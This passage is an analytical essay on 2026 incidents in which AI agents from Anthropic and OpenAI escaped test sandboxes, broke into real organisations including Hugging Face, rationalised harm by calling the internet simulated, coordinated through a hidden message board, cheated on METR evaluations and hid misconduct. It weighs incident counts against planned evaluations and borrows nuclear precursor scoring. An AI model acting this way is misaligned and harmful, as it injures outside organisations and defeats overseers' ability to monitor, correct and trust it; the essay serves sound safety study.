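Reward hacking also explains Claude's biased reasoning less well than it explains the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic searched its training records and found mild forms of biased reasoning in about 3.4% of Mythos 5's attempts early in training and 2.0% late in training. If the rewards had directly encouraged biased reasoning, it should have become more common. Anthropic found no single root cause.

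It did find two likely contributors. In about 0.025% of its training attempts, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website was only simulated, which was true in those cases. Models may also have learned to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because so much of their training takes place in simulations.

The other contributor was Anthropic's choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release. It trained two, one of which practised on tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version, which staff found more pleasant to use and which had only slightly worse alignment scores. In a later experiment, Anthropic took a copy of the model from midway through training and continued training it with a wider set of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to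 10, where a lower score means less biased reasoning, the copy finished at about 2.8 on average, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake.

### Opportunity and disposition

The two diagnoses sound like rivals, but they answer different questions. A faulty setup gives an agent the opportunity to do harm, and the agent's disposition affects what it does with the opportunity:

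P(harm) = P(opportunity) × P(harmful action, given the opportunity)

Harm requires both a faulty setup and a misaligned model, so showing that one was necessary doesn't rule out the other as a cause. Anthropic is right that a sealed sandbox would have prevented its incidents, but that doesn't excuse how its models behaved.

The experiments separate the effects of the setup and the model fairly well. Opus 4.7's rate fell from 69% to zero when only the information it had changed. In the simulated Hugging Face scenario, the setup stayed the same and a change in training raised the attack rate from zero to 38%. Anthropic also reran the moment when Mythos 5 committed to its plan, using both Mythos 5 and other models. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of reruns, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always did. But Opus 5 almost never held back at the corresponding point in the internal research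 model's run, so a model's disposition seems to depend a good deal on the situation.

It makes little sense, then, to ask what percentage of an incident was the setup's fault. The factors also affect each other. OpenAI's agents had no open path to the internet and made one, so their persistence gave them more opportunities. The setup diagnosis is weakest here, because a persistent and capable agent will turn more of an operator's small mistakes into openings. And if flawed training tasks taught the agents to be that persistent, part of the model's fault began months earlier as a fault in the training setup.

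### What the models believed

It is hardest to establish whether Mythos 5 sincerely believed that the internet was simulated. It may have deceived itself, or it may have known that the internet was real and written that it was simulated. Its contradictory answers show that it can't have reported its beliefs honestly every time, but Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

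In the rerun, a plain statement stopped the original plan. This is some evidence that the model was sincere, because a model that had known the truth all along would have learned nothing from the statement. But the statement may also have worked by making the excuse impossible to maintain, and the result is consistent with both explanations.

Investigators also used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into ordinary language. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the translation contained signs that it took them to be real. The tool's translations sometimes include made-up details, and Anthropic regards the result as weak evidence. The company's researchers disagreed about some of these questions, including what it means for a model to hold a belief.

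Whether a model believes what it writes in its chain of thought matters for choosing a remedy. A model that is honestly mistaken needs better information and better judgement about evidence. If a model knows the truth and writes something else, developers can't rely on its chain of thought to warn them. Sincerity matters less for deciding whether Mythos 5 acted badly, because the model carried on in reruns where it had just written that the target might be real.

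In OpenAI's case, the doubt is mostly about the agents' motives. They knew they were breaking the test's rules, but some may have mistaken other agents' requests for legitimate instructions, since OpenAI had trained its models to work together. It is also unclear why they wanted a high score. In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI defines reward-seeking as behaviour that a model adjusts to what it thinks its grader rewards. This includes both models that want approval for its own sake and models that use it to protect another aim, such as avoiding modification. Either kind would have tried to fool the scorer in July, so the attempt alone can't show which kind OpenAI had.

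## Did planned evaluations predict the behaviour?

A planned evaluation is a test designed in advance to measure what a model can do or tends to do. Developers publish the results when they release a model, so their expectations before July 2026 are on record. Anthropic had already reported that its models sometimes ignored rules to finish a task, and METR had found that OpenAI's newest public model cheated at a record rate. But the published assessments gave little idea of how far such behaviour would go.

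### What was on record

On 7 April Anthropic published two documents about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release largely because of its hacking skill. The *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) put the risk from the model's misaligned actions at "very low, but higher than for previous models". The *System Card* (2026) called the model the best-aligned Anthropic had released, but also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to an expert mountaineering guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice would because clients hire experts for harder climbs.

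Anthropic had seen a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user asked an early version to break out of a secured sandbox and message the researcher in charge. It did both, but it also posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. Other early versions looked for credentials that Anthropic had withheld, or published internal material against a user's wishes. When a researcher asked one to stop a single evaluation, it stopped everyone's evaluations of that kind. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, early versions seemed to know they were breaking a rule and tried to hide it.

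The "very low" verdict is hard to check against the events of July because it concerned a much larger risk. Anthropic was estimating the risk that the model would greatly increase the chance of a later disaster, such as by making a global catastrophe 50% more likely. It examined six routes to such an outcome, including sabotage of safety research and hidden flaws in code that later models could exploit. All six started with the model's use inside Anthropic, and none involved a break-in at an unrelated company during a test.

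The same document was more accurate about practical weaknesses. Anthropic warned that its sandboxes "may sometimes be misconfigured in a way that could allow escapes" by a model this capable, and that its main automated monitoring did not cover most evaluations. The company also admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security that showed "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

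In May METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, for which it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the assessment found that agents inside AI companies "plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal 'rogue deployment'", meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. This was the earlier finding closest to what happened inside OpenAI, where agents were already exchanging notes through the package service. However, it concerned what agents might do within a company more than the danger to outsiders.

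Anthropic published its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two are the same model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards for public use. Anthropic judged the alignment risk to be low. In tests of its conduct, Mythos 5 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, slightly worse than Mythos Preview and better than every other earlier Claude model. It still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and its internal activity suggested that it knew they were wrong at the time. The shortcomings at work that Anthropic listed included an attempt to avoid a second review by claiming that a human had written the model's code.

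METR (2026) reported on 26 June that it had tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model completes in half of its attempts. Sol cheated by exploiting faults in the tests or using forbidden methods, and did so more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these a reliable measurement.

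OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including the model's attempts to get another copy to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found the overall picture reassuring. It reasoned that if OpenAI could catch and report such misconduct, it would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies, and it credited the company with monitoring internal use extensively. On the same day, OpenAI's agents took administrator control of the package service. OpenAI did not monitor agents' reasoning in the tests from which they later attacked Hugging Face.

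METR's testing agreement required OpenAI to approve the post before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, classed Sol as "High" capability in cybersecurity. By then, agents in OpenAI's hacking tests had been back on the internet for more than a day.

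### Why the audits gave no warning

After investigating its own incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had never tested a hacking exercise with signs of both a real and a simulated setting and no intended solution within the exercise's limits.

This combination matters because a model that can solve its task has little reason to look elsewhere. In an obviously fake setting, an attack on a stranger's server harms nobody and reveals little about the model. The model may well stop if the setting is obviously real, as Mythos 5 mostly did when investigators told it outright that it was on the public internet. When the signs are mixed, a model that is stuck can rationalise continuing.

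An ordinary breakdown can produce this combination, as happened in two of Anthropic's four incidents. Anthropic could have tested for it without foreseeing a particular attack, by asking what its agents would do when a test broke.

In April Anthropic wrote that its automated audits had trouble imitating the long sessions on networked computers during which the early versions of Mythos Preview had misbehaved. It admitted that it had not known how risky those versions were when it first gave them to staff, and said that "this kind of surprise sets a concerning precedent". It then improved its tests somewhat, but the incidents it found in July again involved long sessions on networked computers.

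Anthropic also knew from experiments that an audit could miss a misaligned model. It had run four exercises to test whether its auditing methods could detect models trained to misbehave. According to Anthropic, the methods worked in the earlier exercises but failed in the latest one. The model in that exercise put flaws into code only after several sessions with the same memory file, and the audit never recreated those conditions. Anthropic's monitoring did catch the model, but that monitoring did not cover most evaluations.

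Other alignment tests targeted different faults. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) used simulated workplaces to test for agents that secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled records or coached people to disclose confidential information. In these cases, the model either went along with a harmful request or acted against its instructions for reasons of its own. The agents in the break-ins instead pursued a legitimate assignment far beyond any reasonable limit.

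Planned evaluations did produce the behaviour. All seven of Anthropic's incident runs took place in hacking tests of a kind the company regularly runs before a release. Those tests measured skill, and nobody read the records closely enough to notice the behaviour. The January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was already in Anthropic's files when the company published its April risk update. Closer reading of the existing records might therefore have revealed the behaviour sooner than any new test.

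OpenAI's system card had a more basic limitation, because it covered models that the company was about to release, and the main model in the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release. A public assessment tied to a product launch may never cover such a model, even if it is the developer's most dangerous.

### Tests built after the incidents

Anthropic then tried to recreate the behaviour in three simulated scenarios, which are now part of its standard pre-release testing. An AI auditor sets up each scenario, plays the people and systems the model encounters, and tries to draw out misconduct.

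One scenario is a misconfigured capture-the-flag exercise on a simulated internet, where the only solution lies outside the stated limits. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted malicious software, deceived a person or broke into someone else's system. Another scenario gives the model ordinary technical work, such as software engineering or data processing, that it cannot finish without probing or crossing its sandbox boundary.

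| Model | Runs with a severely harmful act, hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox, technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic's June system card ranked Mythos 5 ahead of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on general conduct, but in the 150 hacking runs it committed severely harmful acts almost four times as often as either. Its good average over many kinds of situation evidently did little to predict its behaviour in this one.

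The sandbox results suggest that part of the problem predates Mythos 5. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 performed worse than all its other production models in every replication, but its chart shows that Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape more often and Opus 4.6 almost as often. If Anthropic had run this test on those two models before it trained Mythos 5, it would probably have seen the tendency then. The scenario had nothing to do with hacking, so the tendency isn't confined to agents told to attack.

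Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox, yet it committed a severely harmful act in a third of the hacking runs. Whatever Anthropic fixed in one setting carried over only partly to the other. The difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in the hacking exercise, about three runs if each model had 150, is too small to be meaningful.

The remaining scenario was the simplified Hugging Face attack, which no production Claude model carried out in any version. This is good news about Claude, but Mythos 5 scored 82% in one scenario and zero in another, even though neither had an honest solution. Because the results depend so much on the details of the scenario, a score of zero in one simulation is weak evidence that a model will behave well in a different situation.

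The high scores need caution too. Anthropic thinks its rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce, because the auditor actively tries to provoke misconduct. It also doesn't know how often real work presents an impossible task with unclear permission. The 82% therefore doesn't estimate how often Mythos 5 would do serious harm in ordinary use, or even in an ordinary hacking test. Comparisons between models are more reliable, though Anthropic is also unsure of the exact order.

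A deeper difficulty is that the models were right about being in a simulation. In every run with a severely harmful act, the model treated something about the situation as fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computer systems were real but treated the people as bots or actors. It never did severe harm after stating that both the systems and the people were real.

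The models may have reasoned well: the messages from supposed humans sounded like AI writing because an AI had written them, and nobody gets hurt in a simulation. Or they may have been looking for an excuse and happened to find a true one. Anthropic suspects this of Mythos 5, although it did not repeat the detailed analysis it had done on the real incident. The suspicion is reasonable, since Mythos 5 also concluded that the setting was fake when it was on the real internet. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 have no such incident for comparison. They concluded less often that the setting was fake, and were less likely to do severe harm when they reached that conclusion.

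### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. In the replications, it apparently made models behave worse, because the belief that nothing was real made harmful acts seem acceptable. The usual worry is the opposite, that a model will behave better when it suspects a test and make the results look too good. The direction of the effect may depend on the kind of test the model suspects. It may feel free to attack if it thinks it is in a hacking game, but it has a reason to be careful if it thinks its conduct is being tested.

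In April, Anthropic thought there was a low risk that evaluation awareness had undermined its conclusions about Mythos Preview. It relied mainly on records of real use by its staff, where there was no test to detect. It also suppressed the model's internal signals that it was being tested and measured how its behaviour changed. Some kinds of misconduct increased modestly, especially cooperation with harmful instructions, while deception and power-seeking changed little. But Anthropic acknowledged that everyday use might not bring out behaviour that appears only in "strange, extreme or novel scenarios", a description that fits the later break-ins.

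By June, Anthropic was reporting that Mythos 5's rates of evaluation awareness were "significant, and not always verbalized". If a model can suspect a test without writing it down, counting its written suspicions gives only a minimum for how often it suspects one. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that Apollo Research, another safety group with early access to Sol, found that it voiced awareness of being tested far less than GPT-5.5 had. Sol may have noticed tests less, or it may have noticed them as much and written less about it.

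Models that suspect they are being tested don't reliably behave better either. In one of the simulated workplaces, Lynch and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. It did so in seven of the 12 runs where it said the situation might be a test, and in four of the eight where it didn't say this. These numbers are too small to show whether suspicion made sabotage more or less likely.

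The later results for Claude Mythos 5.2 look much better but are harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Anthropic tested the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. It also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

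The two figures come from different tests, and considering a possibility is weaker than believing it. But suppose the 96% also applied to a sandbox test of 100 runs. Only four runs would then show how the model acts when it has not raised the possibility. Even if it behaved well in all four, its true rate of misconduct in such runs could be as high as 53%, because a model with that rate would still have about a 5% chance of four clean runs:

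(1 − 0.53)⁴ ≈ 0.05

With 1,000 runs there would be 40 such cases, and if all 40 were clean, the upper limit would fall to about 7%. A developer can reduce this uncertainty with many more runs, but not if the model mentions the possibility every time, because there would then be no such cases to count.

METR had anticipated the problem in its June report on Sol, writing that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer overt faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The improvement in Mythos 5.2 is probably at least partly real, since Anthropic had been removing flawed training tasks and Mythos 5.1 had already stopped trying to leave its sandbox in the earlier replication. It is unknown how much of the fall from 39% to 3.1% would remain if the model believed the setting was real.

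### What was predicted and what was not

The earlier assessments did best on ability and worst on cooperation between agents.

| Feature of the incidents | What was on record | How well it was predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into real networks | Strong results in simulated attacks | In kind and roughly in degree |
| Ignoring limits to finish a task | Reckless acts by Mythos Preview, cheating by Sol | In kind, but not in degree |
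| Gaps in the sandbox | Anthropic's April warning | In kind, but not who would be harmed |
| Explaining away inconvenient evidence | Milder cases in system cards | In kind, but not in degree |
| Sustained deception of outsiders | An attempt to pass off code as a human's | Barely |
| Large-scale cooperation between agents | Attempts to enlist another copy | Not at all in scale |

Outside testers had found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. Anthropic reported that it could also get out of sandboxes that had known flaws or setup mistakes. But the testers found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. About three months later, OpenAI's agents, running on different models, got out through previously unknown flaws.

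Biased reasoning had appeared before the break-ins, but Anthropic says it was not tracking it closely until it investigated them. In a simulated business test, Fable 5 had called price-fixing unethical and then found reasons to join in. When Anthropic later measured the tendency on a 10-point scale, several older models scored worse than Mythos 5, averaging up to about 5.9 compared with roughly 4. The change by the summer was that a model could do more damage by acting on a bad argument.

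Planned evaluations most clearly failed to predict cooperation between agents. In April, Anthropic had considered what would happen if unusual information or a complex plan spread between copies of a model. It expected that if such material reached hundreds of copies over a few days, a staff member would probably come across it, which would limit the danger. Anthropic was describing its own systems, but OpenAI's experience is a fair test of the reasoning. OpenAI's staff came across the agents' message board in May and again on 27 June, but the tests continued.

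## How much should an incident count beside a planned evaluation?

In July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents showed that AI models could work together on a large scale against their operator's intentions, which no planned evaluation had shown. But the incident isn't enough to estimate how often agents would do this, because that depends on how many other agents had the same opportunity and didn't take it.

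An incident proves that something can happen under real conditions, so the realism of the setting isn't in doubt. The agent may also do something that no tester had thought to look for. A planned evaluation estimates how often something happens under conditions the tester chose. The tester can run one situation 150 times, change a detail and run it again, and can count the runs in which nothing went wrong. The two kinds of evidence are hard to weigh when they conflict, for example when a model with clean test results breaks into a company.

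### Counting exposures

An exposure is a run in which the conditions for an incident were present, whether or not one occurred. For the break-ins that began in Irregular's exercises, those conditions were roughly an open internet connection and a task the agent couldn't finish in the intended way.

Suppose that a model does something harmful in either 1 in 10 exposures or 1 in 1,000, and that the two rates seem equally likely before testing. If each test run is a true exposure, 29 clean runs would make the lower rate about 20 times as likely as the higher one.

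Then someone reports that the model has caused at least one incident. Under Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds times a ratio, which is the probability of this news at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower rate. If there were 50 exposures, the two probabilities are:

higher rate: 1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.995

lower rate: 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049

The ratio is about 20, which cancels the effect of the clean tests and leaves the odds about even. But if there were 5,000 exposures, at least one incident was almost certain at either rate (the lower rate gives 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993). The odds are then 20 to 1 before counting the incident and about 19.9 to 1 after.

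The same headline could describe either case, so the report of an incident means little until someone counts the exposures.

How much an incident should count also depends on whether anyone has looked for others. The calculation used "at least one" because that is usually all an outsider knows. If a full review of the 50 exposures finds exactly one incident, the odds in favour of the lower rate rise from 20 to 1 to about 33 to 1, because a rate of 1 in 10 should have produced about five incidents. If the review finds exactly two, the odds become about 3 to 1 in favour of the higher rate. The search after a first incident can therefore provide more evidence than the incident itself.

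### The denominators of 2026

The disclosures of 2026 give several counts that look like rates.

| Case | Count | Out of | Simple rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude break-ins, July review | 6 runs | 141,006 runs that might have had internet access | 1 in 23,500 |
| Claude break-ins, later search | 7 runs | About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 1 in 69 million |
| Unauthorised actions in AISI's test | 10 runs | 122 runs with deliberate internet access | 1 in 12 |
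| Attack on Hugging Face | About 700 agents | Tens of thousands of agents launched | At most about 1 in 29 |
| Attack on Hugging Face | About 700 agents | About 1,200 agents on the message board | 7 in 12 |

In July Anthropic counted 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. That is closer to a count of exposures than a count of all its tests would be, but it is still too broad, because many of those agents may never have got stuck or looked outside the exercise. If only 60 of the runs were true exposures, the harmful rate was 1 in 10. If 6,000 were, it was 1 in 1,000. The published figures are consistent with either rate.

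The first scan missed the January incident and a set of related transcripts, so both the incident count and the denominator were too low. The simple rate fell by a factor of about 2,900 in the later, much broader search, although the agents' behavior had not changed.

That search is more useful as a check for other serious cases. Anthropic reports that the search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A search that catches only half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16 (0.5⁴). The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, so it could easily miss a harmful act that left no such sign.

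AISI's figure of 10 in 122 runs is 8.2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4.5% to 14.4%. That interval accounts only for sampling error, and it wrongly assumes that the runs were independent and alike. Later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, and the seven models behaved very differently. Claude Mythos 5's rate was 21%, with an interval of about 11% to 35%, while five models had no such runs, so the 8.2% average doesn't describe any of the models well.

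The tasks differed too. According to AISI, a misconfigured prompt in some runs led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. In other runs, agents had the instructions they needed and still went beyond that scope. Separate rates for the faulty and correct prompts would be more informative than the overall figure.

OpenAI's case is the hardest to turn into a rate, because the agents persuaded, recruited and instructed one another. Statisticians have a rough formula for how many independent observations a group of connected ones is worth:

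effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the size of the group and r is the correlation between its members' behaviour, from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). For 1,200 agents, the effective number is about two if the correlation is 0.5, and only about ten if it is 0.1. The 700 attackers are strong evidence of what a connected group can do, but they amount to close to a single case for estimating how often such groups attack.

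The data that outside investigators received were also limited. Wijk and colleagues analysed only agents that had used the message board, so they couldn't determine how those agents differed from the many that never found it.

AISI's simple rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's, but the ratio is meaningless as a comparison of how dangerous their tests were, because the two didn't share a definition of an incident or of an exposure. Anthropic counted break-ins at real organisations, while AISI counted any run with an action on the live internet outside the scope of the test. AISI deliberately gave all its agents internet access, whereas Anthropic's denominator includes runs where access was merely possible. The mix of models was also different.

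### What clean tests can rule out

If a model behaves well in 150 independent runs, its true rate could still be about 2%, by the same 5% standard as in the Mythos 5.2 example:

(1 − 0.02)¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

Across a million runs under the same conditions, a rate of 2% would mean about 20,000 harmful acts.

To rule out a rate as low as 1 in 23,500 with the same confidence, a tester would need about 70,000 runs without an incident. If that were the real rate, an ordinary test of 150 runs would have less than a 1% chance of showing even one incident.

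The number of different situations matters too. To measure biased reasoning, Anthropic ran 12 simulated scenarios five times each, giving 60 runs per model. If a model scored zero in all 60, the upper limit on its true rate would be about 5%. But if the five repeats of each scenario always came out alike, the 60 runs would give only as much information as 12, and the limit would be about 22%.

Creating the dangerous conditions in every run, as Anthropic did when it rebuilt the incidents in simulation, is better than endlessly repeating runs. This gives a rate per exposure to those conditions, which can be much higher than the rate per run. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of the simulated hacking exercises, which is compatible with an overall rate of 1 in 23,500 if the same conditions arise in only about one real run in 19,000. How often they arise can't be measured in the simulation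 and has to come from records of real work.

### Which incidents come to light

The known incidents are not a random sample, because someone had to notice each one and decide to disclose it, and the disclosure had to attract enough attention for others to hear of it.

Incidents look rarer than they are because some go undetected. AISI's monitoring raised an alarm about one system, and staff found the rest only when they then reviewed all the runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* argues that almost no other developer could run a search on that scale, and that legal duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it. A developer that searches carefully may therefore appear to have worse models than one that doesn't search and so has nothing to report.

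An agent that hides its actions well is also less likely to be caught. Claude never tried to hide its actions in the seven runs that Anthropic found, but Anthropic could have missed a run in which an agent did.

Developers also have reasons not to disclose what they find, including embarrassment, legal risk and the wishes of the organisations affected. Outside investigators feel some of this pressure too. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

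Disclosures can also come in waves. The announcements from July to October followed OpenAI's first one, so their timing partly reflects when people started looking, and we can't take it as a sudden change in how agents behaved. Anthropic's earliest known case dates from January.

Publicity has the opposite effect and makes incidents seem more common. Reporters covered the ten British runs that went out of bounds, but not the other 112. If the industry ran a million tests a year and one in 100,000 ended in a break-in, there would be about ten break-ins a year, enough for regular headlines despite the very low rate. Pinsent Masons mentions a suspicion that developers are also using the incidents to show off their products. If they are, they have a reason to publicise the most impressive cases.

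Selection can also happen within an incident. Of the four Claude Opus 4.7 runs, Anthropic chose the one with the most aggressive actions to study most closely. That is a sensible way to find out how bad the incident got, but that run is a poor guide to the typical one.

Incidents that go undetected or unreported are missing from a developer's records. Publicity can distort people's impression of the rate, but it doesn't add incidents to those records. The number of known incidents is therefore best treated as a minimum, even if the public overestimates how often agents go wrong.

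### How nuclear regulators score near misses

Nuclear regulators face a similar problem. Serious reactor accidents are too rare for a count of them to be informative, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) learns from smaller events that could have led to one. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme began in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. A review committee had called for this kind of analysis the year before (Sattison, 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*). For the first report, analysts reviewed about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors.

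The programme scores an event by the chance that it would have become an accident. An analyst treats what happened as certain and enters it into a model of that plant. The model lists the remaining ways to reach core damage and the probability that each remaining safeguard fails. Adding up the probabilities of those routes gives the conditional core damage probability. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, an event generally counts as a precursor when this probability is at least one in a million, as important at one in 10,000 and as significant at one in 1,000.

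For example, suppose a plant loses its outside power supply. It has two emergency generators that each fail one time in 50, and staff fail to restore power in time in one case out of ten. If the failures are independent, the score is:

0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.00004

That is 4 in 100,000. Now suppose that one of the generators was out for maintenance when the power failed. The score is then:

1 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002

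This event is 50 times as serious and counts as significant, although in both cases the power went out and came back and nobody was hurt. The probabilities in this example are invented, but similar events have happened. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) lists a 1996 loss of outside power at the Catawba plant, while one generator was unavailable for maintenance, at 2 in 1,000. It lists the faults that inspectors found at Davis-Besse in 2002, including a badly degraded reactor vessel head, at 6 in 1,000.

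The NRC also scores faults that have not yet contributed to an accident. If a pump or generator was out of order, analysts calculate how much this raised the risk of core damage over the whole time it was out of order. One precursor from 2024 was a failed part in a generator's ventilation system that went uncorrected for 274 days. By the same reasoning, the open internet connection in Irregular's exercises was a precursor for as long as it existed, and would have been even if Claude had never used it.

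Scoring prevents a long list of trivial events from hiding a few serious ones. For NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), analysts screened 165 event reports, examined 24 of them more closely and ended up with ten precursors, one of which came from an inspection. Two of the 74 precursors in the decade to 2024 accounted for about 65% of the total risk, so each of those two carried, on average, about 67 times as much risk as one of the other 72.

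A similar score would put the incidents of 2026 in a different order than ranking them by damage would. AISI's case would probably rank high, because so much depended on one volunteer refusing the malicious code. The package that Mythos 5 published would probably rank high too, because it was only by chance that no one but security companies installed it. The false murder tip would rank low, because even if an officer had read it, it is hard to see how it could have led to a catastrophe.

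Nobody can yet put numbers on these cases as the NRC does. Core damage is a well-defined bad outcome with no agreed equivalent in AI. Engineers also have decades of data on how often generators and valves fail, but nobody knows how often a maintainer would accept malicious code from a persistent stranger with several fake supporters. Unlike a generator, an agent might also look for ways around the other safeguards. Next year's incident will probably involve a different model from this year's.

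Getting the data is another problem. Sattison says American nuclear plants were already legally required to report such events when the precursor programme began. The NRC keeps inspectors at every plant, so it can readily detect a failure to report, and the penalties are severe. He also lists commercial secrecy and fear of repercussions among the obstacles to any such programme, and both apply to AI developers.

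Still, the nuclear programme's first models were crude. They used just two sets of standard diagrams, one for each main type of American reactor, and largely ignored the differences between plants, but they were good enough to follow risk across the whole industry. AI developers could also begin with broad classes, such as how many working barriers remained and whether any of them could have stopped a more capable agent. They would have to keep the classes stable. Sattison warns against reading an overall risk trend from the programme's first decades of reports, because the selection rules and risk models kept changing. The same caution applies to counts of AI incidents, because developers keep changing how they search for them.

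### Anecdotes and blind spots

Sceptics think people are reading too much into a handful of odd cases. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* quotes Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, as saying, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of agents "going rogue" obscures the human decisions behind the incidents, and she is more worried about people who deliberately give capable agents the means to do harm. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that AISI's agents attacked real targets, given that they had open internet access and no hacking filters.

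The sceptics have a point that anecdotes can mislead. The best example is when the internal research model stopped its attack, which seemed to suggest that newer models behave better. When Anthropic reran that moment, the model usually continued the attack.

Planned evaluations are also biased, because they miss what their designers didn't think to test. Repeating Anthropic's pre-release audits a thousand more times would not have helped, because none of them recreated the conditions of the break-ins.

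The Bayesian example can include this doubt. The clean tests favoured the lower rate by 20 to 1 only because every test run was assumed to be a true exposure. Suppose instead there is an even chance that the tests never create the dangerous conditions, in which case a clean result was guaranteed at either rate. The same 29 clean runs then favour the lower rate by only about 1.9 to 1. One or more incidents in 50 real exposures would then shift the odds to about 11 to 1 in favour of the higher rate, instead of leaving them even as before. An incident should therefore count for much more when it arises in conditions that the tests never covered.

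The British incident is also easier to call unsurprising in hindsight. AISI ran the test and knew its settings, yet says the agents' behaviour went further than it had anticipated. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. If the outcome was obvious, the people best placed to predict it still missed it. Forecasts written before each test would settle such disputes better than memory.

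Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, draws a different lesson from the same events, which is that this kind of behaviour may be hard to train away. He points out that it has appeared at several developers, even though all of them have enormous financial reasons to prevent it. This is a good argument, but the number of developers overstates the support for it, because several of the cases came from Irregular's exercises. The break-ins and attempted attacks came from three main test setups: Irregular's, OpenAI's own and AISI's.

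The cases outside hacking tests are a better answer to Mitchell because they show that agents can overstep without being told to attack. Nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to hack when they went looking for health statistics, or Claude to attack anything when it submitted forms it should have left alone. Most of these cases were less serious.

### From an incident to a better test

An incident and a planned evaluation are most useful in sequence. After an incident, investigators should first preserve the full record and count the exposures, including runs in which the agent gave up or asked for help. They should also note which barriers still worked, because a precursor score starts with that information.

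Investigators next try to replicate the behaviour to find out whether it was a fluke. They can start by resampling from the original transcript, but they also need to recreate the situation from the beginning, without the model's earlier misconduct in its context. A failed replication is ambiguous, since the behaviour may be rare or the simulation may lack whatever provoked it. If 150 attempts don't reproduce the behaviour, investigators can conclude only that its rate in that simulation is below about 2%.

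Once the behaviour recurs, investigators can vary one condition at a time, such as the instructions, the difficulty of the task, the signs that a target is real, or the presence of other agents. Anthropic learned this way that a clear prohibition stopped Opus 4.7 but proof that the company was real did not, which could not have been established by reading the original transcript.

The last step is to revise the standard test and run it on both old and new models, as Anthropic did with its three simulated scenarios. Testers should keep some versions out of training and hidden from the people who do the training, or a model may learn to pass the test without improving elsewhere. They should also look for similar situations that nobody has encountered yet, because a test built only from past incidents could miss them.

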